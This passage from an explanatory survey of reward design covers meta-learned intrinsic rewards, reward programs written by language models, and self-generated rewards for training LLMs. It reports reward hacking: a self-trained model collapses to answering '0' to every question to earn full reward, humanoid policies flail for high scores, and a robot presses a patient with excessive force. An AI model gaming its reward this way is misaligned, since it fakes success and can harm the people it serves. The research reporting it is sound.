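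In the last world, *Non-stationary ABC*, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, and the two swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap was due, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still earning the most. This made the policy more random, so the agent recovered faster after the swap. An agent judged on each episode separately would have no reason to abandon its best behaviour before the swap.

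Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. A reward network that received only the current step did much worse because it couldn't account for where the agent had been. Training on the return from one episode instead of the whole lifetime hurt results in every world except Empty Rooms.

### What a reward can transfer that a policy can't

Experience from earlier tasks could also be used to train a policy directly. RL² trains a recurrent policy on many tasks to maximise the lifetime return, and the policy keeps its memory across episodes. RL² did better than the learned reward when researchers compared them. Its policy could walk around the grid and head for objects from the first step, whereas an agent with a learned reward had to learn this from scratch. The learned reward eventually reached a similar level, and it beat MAML, which learns a starting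 policy designed to adapt in a few updates.

The ranking changed when the researchers swapped the agent's controls in Random ABC, left with right and up with down. RL² and MAML then did poorly, because they had learned policies for the original controls. New agents trained on the learned reward did well, because that reward depends on where the agent goes, not on which actions take it there. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although the outer loop had trained only policy-gradient agents.

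The paper describes this as the difference between knowing "what" to do and knowing "how" to do it. That seems fair when the controls change, but the evidence comes from one room of 25 cells. The goals and layout were the same as in training, so the test doesn't show that the reward would carry over to a different kind of task.

### Where the outer loop goes wrong

An exact gradient of the lifetime return would have to pass back through every policy update in the lifetime, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues backpropagated through only five updates and trained a second recurrent network to predict the rest of the lifetime return, so that later effects were still counted. The outer loop can then credit an agent for finding out early what A is worth, but the credit is only as accurate as the prediction. LIRPG backpropagates through a single update and evaluates it by the episode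 return, so it can't credit a low-return episode for providing information that helps in later episodes.

Training the reward also takes a lot of computation. For each world, the researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. In Empty Rooms, these settings imply about 500 million steps of experience, while a new agent's entire lifetime is at most 20,000 steps. That much training can be worthwhile only if many agents use the reward afterwards. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, uses the term "weak mitigation" for results showing only that some reward helps a limited agent. Such results don't show whether the same computation would have helped more if the agent itself had used it.

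A learned reward depends on the tasks it was trained on. The Empty Rooms reward stops agents from exploring after they reach the first goal because no training task had more than one goal. In a building with a small prize near the entrance and a large one further in, it would keep agents at the small prize. A count bonus makes agents waste time in Empty Rooms but would work better than the learned reward in that building.

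The learned reward also isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because its form is unrestricted and the theorem about potential-based shaping doesn't apply. This is partly deliberate. The LIRPG paper argues that a limited agent may end up with a better policy if the reward changes which policy is theoretically optimal. The only protection is the outer loop's measurement of extrinsic return, and the result on *Ant* shows that this can fail.

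Learning a reward is also difficult because the policy changes at the same time. If the reward changes too fast, the policy is always optimizing an outdated version of it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) addresses this by updating the policy more often than the reward. How fast a reward can safely change is still an open problem (Bahrpeyma, 2026).

### When there is no extrinsic reward to learn from

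If both arms of the slot machine paid nothing, the slope in step 2 would be zero and η would never change. The same happens in the ten-cell corridor if the robot never reaches the goal, because every extrinsic return is then zero. In that case, a gradient can't correct even the harmful bonus of 0.5 per step to the right. An outer loop that tried several bonuses and compared the results could still find a better one.

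Self-supervised Online Reward Shaping (SORS), a 2021 method, avoids differentiating through the policy step but has the same weakness. According to Devidze, it ranks the agent's own attempts by their extrinsic return and fits a reward that puts them in the same order. If every attempt scores zero, it has no ranking to learn from.

EXPLORS, which Devidze developed with Parameswaran Kamalaruban and Adish Singla, adds a novelty bonus to get the process started. The agent trains on the sum

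R(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s)

where R is the extrinsic reward and R_φ is the learned one. The bonus is

B(s) = λ / √((λ/B_max)² + n(s))

with n(s) the number of visits to s and to states that the designer has grouped with it. A state that the agent has never visited gives exactly B_max, which stops the bonus from becoming infinite.

EXPLORS also simplifies the outer loop. LIRPG needs the derivative of the policy, so it works only with policy-gradient agents. EXPLORS replaces the real learner in the calculation with a simpler one that has a separate parameter for every state and action and looks one step ahead. The resulting rule raises the learned reward for an action, relative to the others, if the action led to more extrinsic return than the agent usually gets from that state, and lowers it if the action led to less. This requires only a record of what the agent did and how likely it was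 to do it, so the rule also works with Q-learning.

A theorem shows how the two added terms complement each other. An agent starts in the middle of a chain of cells, with a reward beyond the right-hand end and nothing on the left. For a chain with 20 cells on each side, the formulas give the following numbers of steps before a simplified learner finds the best policy:

| Added reward | Steps needed |
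|---|---|
| None | at least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward only | at least 524,288 on average |
| Novelty bonus only | 840 |
| Both | at most 42 |

The learned reward is useless on its own here because the agent almost never gets a result to learn from. The bonus gets the agent to the goal, and the learned reward then cuts the remaining work by a factor of 20, which is also the distance to the goal in cells. We would expect this match if the plain learner passed information about the goal back only one cell per attempt.

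Devidze also reports faster learning in three small navigation tasks, including versions with states that distract the agent. Like the grid worlds of 2020, these tasks are far simpler than *Montezuma's Revenge*. The bonus depends on a person grouping similar states sensibly, and the learned term can't correct a grouping so coarse that the agent never reaches the goal.

### From learning a reward to learning the update rule

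Some recent progress has come from making the computation more efficient. The outer loop requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory to calculate with standard software. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) rearrange the calculation and report that it needs less than a tenth of the memory in some set-ups and up to 25% less time.

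In LIRPG, the outer loop learns the reward network, but people designed the policy-gradient update that uses its output. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) presents DiscoRL, a method in which the outer loop learns the update too.

A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy and several lists of predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes a sequence of the agent's outputs and extrinsic rewards and produces a target for each output. The agent trains to match these targets, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained this way earn more extrinsic reward. DiscoRL can therefore learn what is useful for the agent to predict, whereas in a conventional algorithm a person chooses a quantity such as future return.

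The researchers developed one rule on the 57 standard Atari games. It outperformed all existing hand-designed rules there and also did better than established methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels that they had not used to develop it. A rule developed in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. This supports the suspicion that small training tasks limit what an outer loop can learn, and is a reason to be cautious about the grid-world results for learned rewards.

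A learned reward is still easier to move between learning algorithms. It is a single number per step, which Q-learning and policy-gradient methods can use equally readily, whereas DiscoRL's rule requires an agent that produces the outputs its meta-network uses. Researchers can also inspect the reward. In Random ABC, they could see which object it favoured in each episode.

Both approaches depend on an extrinsic reward that measures success correctly, because the outer loop optimizes only that reward. Silver and Sutton have suggested using people's feedback as the outer loop's target instead.

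## Can a language model write the reward and revise it from training results?

An outer loop that learns a reward from extrinsic returns can't learn if every attempt fails. A language model can write a reasonable first reward before any agent has trained, because its training text includes a good deal about buttons, doors and robot arms. It writes the reward as a short program, which might return a higher value the closer a robot's gripper is to a button. It can then use the agent's training results to correct the program.

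### The loop

*Eureka* (2023) set the pattern for this approach:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes several reward programs.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy under each program.
3. A *fitness function* scores each policy on the task itself.
4. The system adds the round's best program, its score and a summary of its training to the prompt, and asks the model for a new batch.

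After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the best program from any round. Unlike the gradient-based outer loop, this loop needs only a score for each finished policy, so it works with any learning algorithm.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of a real Eureka run, in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward programs. All eight ran without errors, and each was used to train a PPO policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, which shows why it is worth sampling several programs. Eureka kept the best program and told the model how its components, such as "reach", "press" and "center", had changed during training. The model then revised the program.

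The figures for each component can show why a reward failed. Suppose the model wrote the corridor reward as 0.5 per step to the right plus 1 at the goal. The "step" component would rise throughout training while the "goal" component stayed at zero. That pattern suggests the robot is moving back and forth, and the model could then add a penalty for steps to the left.

Programs found this way often beat rewards that experts wrote. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Eureka on six simulated robot tasks, and Eureka's rewards gave better results than the simulator's own on four. Eureka's reward raised the score from 11.4 to 19.2 on one task with a robot hand, but lowered it from 6.9 to 4.9 with a different hand.

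### How much does revising help?

Researchers have since added many refinements to the loop, usually testing each in their own environments. *Bird's-Eye View*, a paper from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a common test called BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design) and uses it to compare six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and a typical search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight.

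REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other methods showed no consistent differences, except that CARD did worse than the rest. CARD writes one reward per round and so used about a tenth of the training, and it trailed by less than the researchers expected. All six methods were reimplementations, some with smaller searches than the originals. REvolve normally relies on human preferences, but here it used the benchmark's own reward or success signal.

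Later rounds of revision brought smaller improvements. Most of the reward programs were weighted sums, and the model mainly adjusted the weights instead of changing the structure. The revisions also did not bring the programs closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, as measured by a distance between reward functions.

Another experiment with Eureka separated the effect of feedback from the effect of writing more programs. The researchers divided a fixed number of programs into many small rounds or a few large ones. With 16 programs, the division made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, which were harder, a single round did worst, so feedback helped there. With 80 programs, a single round with no feedback did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. Writing more programs at the start can therefore replace much of the revision, at least for tasks like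 these.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices across three methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, not the last version;
- summarising the feedback;
- scoring candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

Neither tips on reward engineering nor the environment's source code, one of Eureka's main inputs, brought a clear benefit. If none of the 30 had any effect, about one would still look helpful by chance under 95% confidence intervals, so the four that looked helpful are probably not all luck.

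To see whether simple choices were enough, the researchers started from a method called RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA, including having the model describe its design before writing code and keeping the old reward unless a new one beats it. ERA-S changes only the signal that ranks the candidates. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and excluding the tasks used in development did not change that order.

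It is less clear which part of the method mattered. The versions just before ERA-U led RDA by only 0.01 in success rate, while ERA-U led by 0.21. But ERA-U introduced the new rule for choosing a policy version, turned off early stopping and raised the number of trained policies to 40, all at once.

Chang and colleagues report that a more elaborate search also improves results. They give the language model three roles, one to invent unusual rewards, one to stabilise good ones and one to combine them, and keep a pool of the five best rewards so far. On a scale where the simulator's own rewards score 1, their method averaged 2.49 over six tasks, compared with 2.15 for the best earlier method and 1.46 for Eureka. These results don't necessarily conflict with BIRD's, because the pool prevents a bad round from displacing a good reward. ERA-U's rule about keeping the old reward is a simpler way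 to do this.

### Who judges the policies?

Eureka requires a fitness function, which is often as hard to write as the reward. A success rate also doesn't measure how the agent succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. When trained with Eureka's reward, it threw the package to the target, which still counted as a success.

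BIRD calls a method *supervised* if it receives the benchmark's score during the search and *unsupervised* if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues' method, RDA, is unsupervised. It uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to split the instruction into subtasks such as walking to the package and standing behind it. The model then uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains its scores. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score and revises it using the explanations, which can identify faults such as the humanoid throwing the package.

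Lee and colleagues report that on four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed instructions better than Eureka's and had similar success rates. But another vision-language model judged how well the policies followed instructions, and it may miss the same errors as the one that guided the search.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards for agents in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. The agents had to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and no simple score measures all of this. In each round, the language model wrote ten rewards, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the winner for use in the next round. The final agents trained for as long as GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed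 agent, which had beaten top human players.

The researchers ran ten searches with each version of the system. They counted an agent as valid if its time in collisions and off the track stayed within limits based on GT Sophy's driving.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
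| Five trained rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few human comments therefore made a large difference, mostly by keeping the driving within the rules. When choosing between agents, the automatic judge agreed with people 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which people agreed with one another. Its agreement was 71% with driving data alone and 63% with video alone. The judge relied mainly on the driving data, although the human raters saw only video.

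Even checking whether a physical robot has succeeded usually takes a person. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and had them write a program to do the check. The program for inserting a pin into a 4 mm hole combined the camera's view of the alignment, the gripper's height and an estimate of the force. People assessed the program before the agents used it to improve their policies. The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks including this one, with up to eight retries per attempt.

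### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural it looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order.

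| Task set | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, and the 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. The averages suggest different causes for the two weak correlations. On Assistax, the raters were too generous because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave credit for movement that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

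Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The policies flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling as a person would. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward. Rewriting the training reward can't fix this problem if the search selects candidates by such a flawed score.

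In the Assistax benchmark, a simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences.

Using a vision model as the judge does not solve the problem. Its ratings differed most from the benchmark scores on the best policies, by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. An unsupervised search may therefore lose reliable guidance just as its policies become good. The researchers recommend giving the judge the measurements the task depends on, such as speed or contact force, and the *Gran Turismo* results support this. But these measurements help detect excessive force only if somebody has asked the judge to consider it.

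### Training the model that writes the reward

Eureka's language model learns from earlier trials only through its prompt, because its weights never change. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (DERL; Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model that writes the rewards. This model, which has only 0.5 billion parameters, proposes a group of rewards, and each reward is used to train a separate policy. The policy's success rate on validation tasks then serves as the model's reward, and GRPO makes the better proposals more likely. Unlike LIRPG, DERL doesn't need to differentiate through the policy's training.

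The proposer doesn't write arbitrary code. It combines four measurements that people have defined, using arithmetic. For tasks in text-based worlds, g₁ is 1 for success, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average quality of the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible reward is

g₁ + g₂ · (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

If an agent succeeds in six steps with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the measurements are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the reward is 1.25.

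Cheng and colleagues tested DERL in a text-based household (ALFWorld) and a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld). The table gives success rates in percent. "New" means task types absent from training.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four measurements | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
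| Best hand-designed method | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one reward throughout | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a new reward for each stage | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The benefit over a hand-designed reward is clearest on the new ALFWorld tasks. The 98.2 result needs replication, because the same change of method doubled the score on familiar science tasks but added barely a point on new science tasks.

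DERL's gains were small in mathematics, where checking the answer already gives a reliable reward. It raised accuracy on the MATH test from 59.1% to at most 60.9%. Averaging the correct-answer check with three other checks, two of which reward formatting, lowered accuracy to 54.9%.

Another experiment tested whether training the proposer was worthwhile. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, policies trained on DERL's final reward scored 79.2%. Using a fixed GPT-4o as the proposer, and giving it the previous round's scores, reached 77.2%. Random search reached 76.5% and the correct-answer reward alone 75.8%. GPT-4o was already an old model, so a stronger one might close the gap. The search also takes a lot of compute. With eight proposals in each of eight rounds, it needs 64 training runs to gain 3.4 points over the correct-answer reward alone.

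DERL can correct for a badly chosen measurement. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of one, so that it penalised correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. But DERL can only use the measurements it is given, whereas Eureka's model can write new ones.

### Rewarding game events by their meaning

A reward program needs a state that it can read, such as the position of a gripper. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game with a vast number of possible situations, much of the useful information comes as text messages. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) cites results in which RND and two similar novelty bonuses did no better than the extrinsic reward alone on the NetHack tasks below. Messages about a staircase and a wall may be equally new, but only the staircase leads deeper into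 the dungeon.

*Motif* (2023) uses a language model to compare pairs of messages from earlier games and choose which is better for the player, based on what the messages mean. In one example, Llama 2 70B chose a message about a staircase and a helmet over "It's solid stone." Developers also use AI judgements of this kind to train chat models.

A smaller network r then learns scores that agree with these choices. It assumes that the model prefers message 1 to message 2 with probability

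P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2))

With scores of 2 and 0, for example, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible. An agent then trains on the game's reward plus the score as an intrinsic reward, counting only messages that score above a threshold. The language model doesn't have to run during play, which can last for billions of steps.

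Motif needs a varied set of messages before training begins, and it collected them with an agent trained for a billion steps on the game's score. Collecting messages this way is awkward for a method aimed at tasks with sparse rewards, because it requires a reward that is already easy to learn from.

ONI, the system that Zheng, Henaff and colleagues built, removes this requirement. The agent plays without waiting while a separate computer runs an 8-billion-parameter language model on some of its recent messages. In about 20 hours and two billion steps, the model labelled roughly 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. The researchers tried three ways of turning its answers into a reward:

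- *Retrieval* stores a label of "helpful" (1) or "unhelpful" (0) for each message and gives 0 for any message without a label.
- *Classification* trains a network on these labels, so it can also judge new messages.
- *Ranking* learns from pairs of messages, like Motif.

They tested these on the game's score and on three tasks with sparse rewards: reaching the staircases on the third and fourth levels, and finding a character called the Oracle. An agent trained only on the extrinsic reward failed completely on the sparse tasks. ONI with classification matched Motif on everything except the Oracle task, where it still did well. That task is a poor measure of skill, however, because earlier agents had found ways to hack its reward.

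Retrieval did nearly as well as classification, probably because some messages, such as those about killing a monster, recur often. But when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse and classification hardly changed. Ranking brought no clear gain over yes-or-no labels.

The reward still needs to account for novelty. Motif and ONI both include an episodic term, and another method that scores messages by their meaning failed completely until it included one.

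With that term, this other method came close to Motif and ONI on these early parts of the game without using a language model. It rewards messages whose words resemble those of a written goal, but it failed when the wording of the goal mattered. Its agents behaved almost identically whether the goal was to collect gold but not kill monsters or to kill monsters but not collect gold. Agents trained with ONI's retrieval reward concentrated on gold under the first goal and on fighting under the second.

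## Can a language model learn from rewards it derives from its own answers?

Motif and ONI used a language model to score a separate agent's progress. A language model can also score its own answers and train on those scores. Researchers are interested in this for questions that nobody has answered yet, because a verifiable reward needs a known solution or a test. Most of these *self-generated rewards* measure either how certain the model was while writing an answer or how well its answers agree.

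### Certainty and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, train a model on its *self-certainty*. This measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the uniform distribution U, which gives all tokens the same probability. For a question x and an answer y of |y| tokens, the reward is

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

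where KL(U ‖ p) is the average of log(1 / (|V| p(v))) over all |V| tokens v in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would score 0.05, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08.

Another certainty reward is negative entropy:

r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ H(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)),  where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

It gives −1.33 and −0.17 for the same two cases. It reaches its maximum of zero when the model puts all its probability on one token at every step.

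To measure agreement, the model writes N answers to the same question:

r(x, yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ ends in the most common final answer among the N, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call this a majority vote, although the most common answer may have less than half the votes. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, each of the five 12s gets a reward of 1. GRPO then uses these rewards the same way it uses verifiable rewards.

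Both rewards rely on a correlation with correctness that exists before this training. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models are less confident when a task is unfamiliar or they lack the relevant knowledge. Agreement works when wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. The right answer will almost always be the most common among 64 samples. But if a common mistake produces the same wrong number 40% of the time, that number will usually be the most common, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

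### Early gains

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions, without the answers, using rewards based on majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
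|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues' self-certainty reward worked almost as well as training on correct answers. After training on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty and to 63.6% with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, self-certainty raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%.

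Some gains of this kind probably come from learning to write a usable answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B produced so much repetitive text that it scored 0.2% on GSM8K's school math problems. After self-certainty training it scored 71.1%, and new mathematical knowledge can't explain so large a jump.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a self-generated reward does to a model's probabilities. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π. The best policy for that objective is

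π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With a majority-vote reward, every answer that agrees with the winner is multiplied by e^(1/β) before this rescaling. If the winner starts with probability p, it ends with

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

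With p = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.39, and p* is 3.69 / (3.69 + 0.5) ≈ 0.88. This calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is right. If it is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 88%, but if it is wrong and the right answer starts at 30%, accuracy falls to 7%.

Repeating the vote with the new model as the reference raises the winner's probability to 0.98, and doing so again raises it to 0.998. A real update moves only part of the way, but He et al. prove that the probability still approaches 1, provided that each update raises it and the majority answer to each question never changes. They extend the analysis to certainty rewards and call the effect *sharpening*, because the model puts more probability on the answers that were already most likely.

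A KL penalty measured from the original model would stop the first example at 0.88. In practice β is too small for the penalty to matter. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005, which makes the factor e²⁰⁰.

If sharpening were the only effect of training, single answers would become as accurate as the starting model's majority vote and then stop improving. Sampling more answers would no longer help, since they would all be the same. Novelty bonuses are meant to counter this narrowing. He and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on 25 questions, one at a time, with a certainty reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's most likely answer was right.

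### Rise and fall

With longer training on many questions, scores can fall instead of levelling off. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote among 32 answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model's peak scores matched those from training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its scores were similar at first but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while scores from training on correct answers continued to improve.

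The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote almost random tokens and then gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-generated rewards. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Training eventually failed under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

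The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer taught the model to write very short answers, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a phrase the model has already written several times is easy to predict and raises the average. Self-certainty and majority vote deteriorated most slowly.

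### A model that answered 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give a clear example of the collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its scores improved for a while but fell after about 500 steps. Two answers from step 846 show what it had learned:

- One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. The model worked out that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose at 342 grams per mole, which is 68.4 grams. Its final answer was 0.
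- Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. The model derived τ₀/k, which is correct. Its final answer was again 0.

Both answers earned the full reward of 1 because the other samples also ended in 0. The model could still do the calculations, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

Sharpening alone can't explain this. If the model had only become surer of its original majority answers, it would have kept a different answer for each question, and most would not have been 0. The proof by He and colleagues excludes a collapse to one answer by assuming that the majority answers stay the same. But the reward compares answers only within a question, so a model can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every question, which is much easier to learn than chemistry.

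### What decides when a model collapses

The starting model makes a large difference. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training, on mathematics and science. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair a model that had failed, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained its base version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions that included the full reasoning. After that, majority-vote training raised its test scores, but it did not when the solutions left out the reasoning. They attribute the difference to *faithfulness*, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer. They used another language model to assess faithfulness, and its assessments agreed fairly well with a small human check.

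The number of training questions also affects whether training collapses. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on samples of different sizes from DAPO, training was stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. It was also stable on the 40 questions of a mathematics contest, the kind of small test set that TTRL often uses. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues improved Llama models by majority vote, whereas Rahman and colleagues, who used 1,024 questions, did not.

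Shafayat et al. suggest a reason. Once all the sampled answers to a question agree, their advantages are zero and the question has no further effect. With 30 questions, this soon happens to all of them, and training effectively stops. With thousands, the model keeps meeting questions on which its answers disagree, and it can remove all of that disagreement at once by giving the same answer to every question. He et al. add that training on a small set changes the model less. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

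Training on a small set of questions seems safe even when the majority votes are wrong. He et al. chose 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was incorrect. Within about 100 training steps, the majority answers were wrong on all 32, yet the model's scores on two other mathematics tests improved.

He and colleagues also measured how soon models collapse. Their measure, the *Model Collapse Step*, is the training step at which *reward accuracy*, the agreement between the self-generated reward and the correct one, falls below 1%. Of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and the measure predicted those gains better than pass@k did. Measuring all seven models took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train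 them in the ordinary way.

Contrary to what He and colleagues say, the measure needs correct answers, because they define reward accuracy by comparing the self-generated reward with the correct one. Developers could still use the measure to choose a model before an expensive training run, but they would need some questions with known answers, and the evidence for the correlation comes from only seven models.

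### When wrong votes do no harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only sharpened the model's existing answer to each question, it couldn't have beaten its starting majority vote. They attribute the gain to learning across questions, since each update adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to a single set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

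A wrong vote therefore matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong votes. Suppose each question pushes the model one unit in a useful direction that all questions share, and five units in a direction of its own. Over 100 questions, the useful pushes add up to 100 units, while the others mostly cancel, leaving about 50. Over 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 for the useful pushes and about 500 for the others. But if wrong votes all push the same way, their total grows as fast as the useful one, and a larger batch doesn't help.

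To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from each reward with the update from correct answers, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated the cosine between the two directions for a very large batch. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. (Because these are estimates, they can slightly exceed 1.)

| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Cosine |
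|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |
| Length of the response | – | −0.415 |

Random errors left the direction intact, but the same number of errors nearly ruined it when they were concentrated on long correct responses and short incorrect ones. Majority vote did well because its mistakes differed from question to question, while self-certainty favours a confident style on every question. The result for majority vote held for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

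This also helps explain He and colleagues' result with 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong. Training on them may have strengthened habits that help with other questions, such as working in careful steps, even as it reinforced the wrong answers. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, 13 of 66 hard test problems that started with a wrong majority answer ended with a right one, although none of them was used in training.

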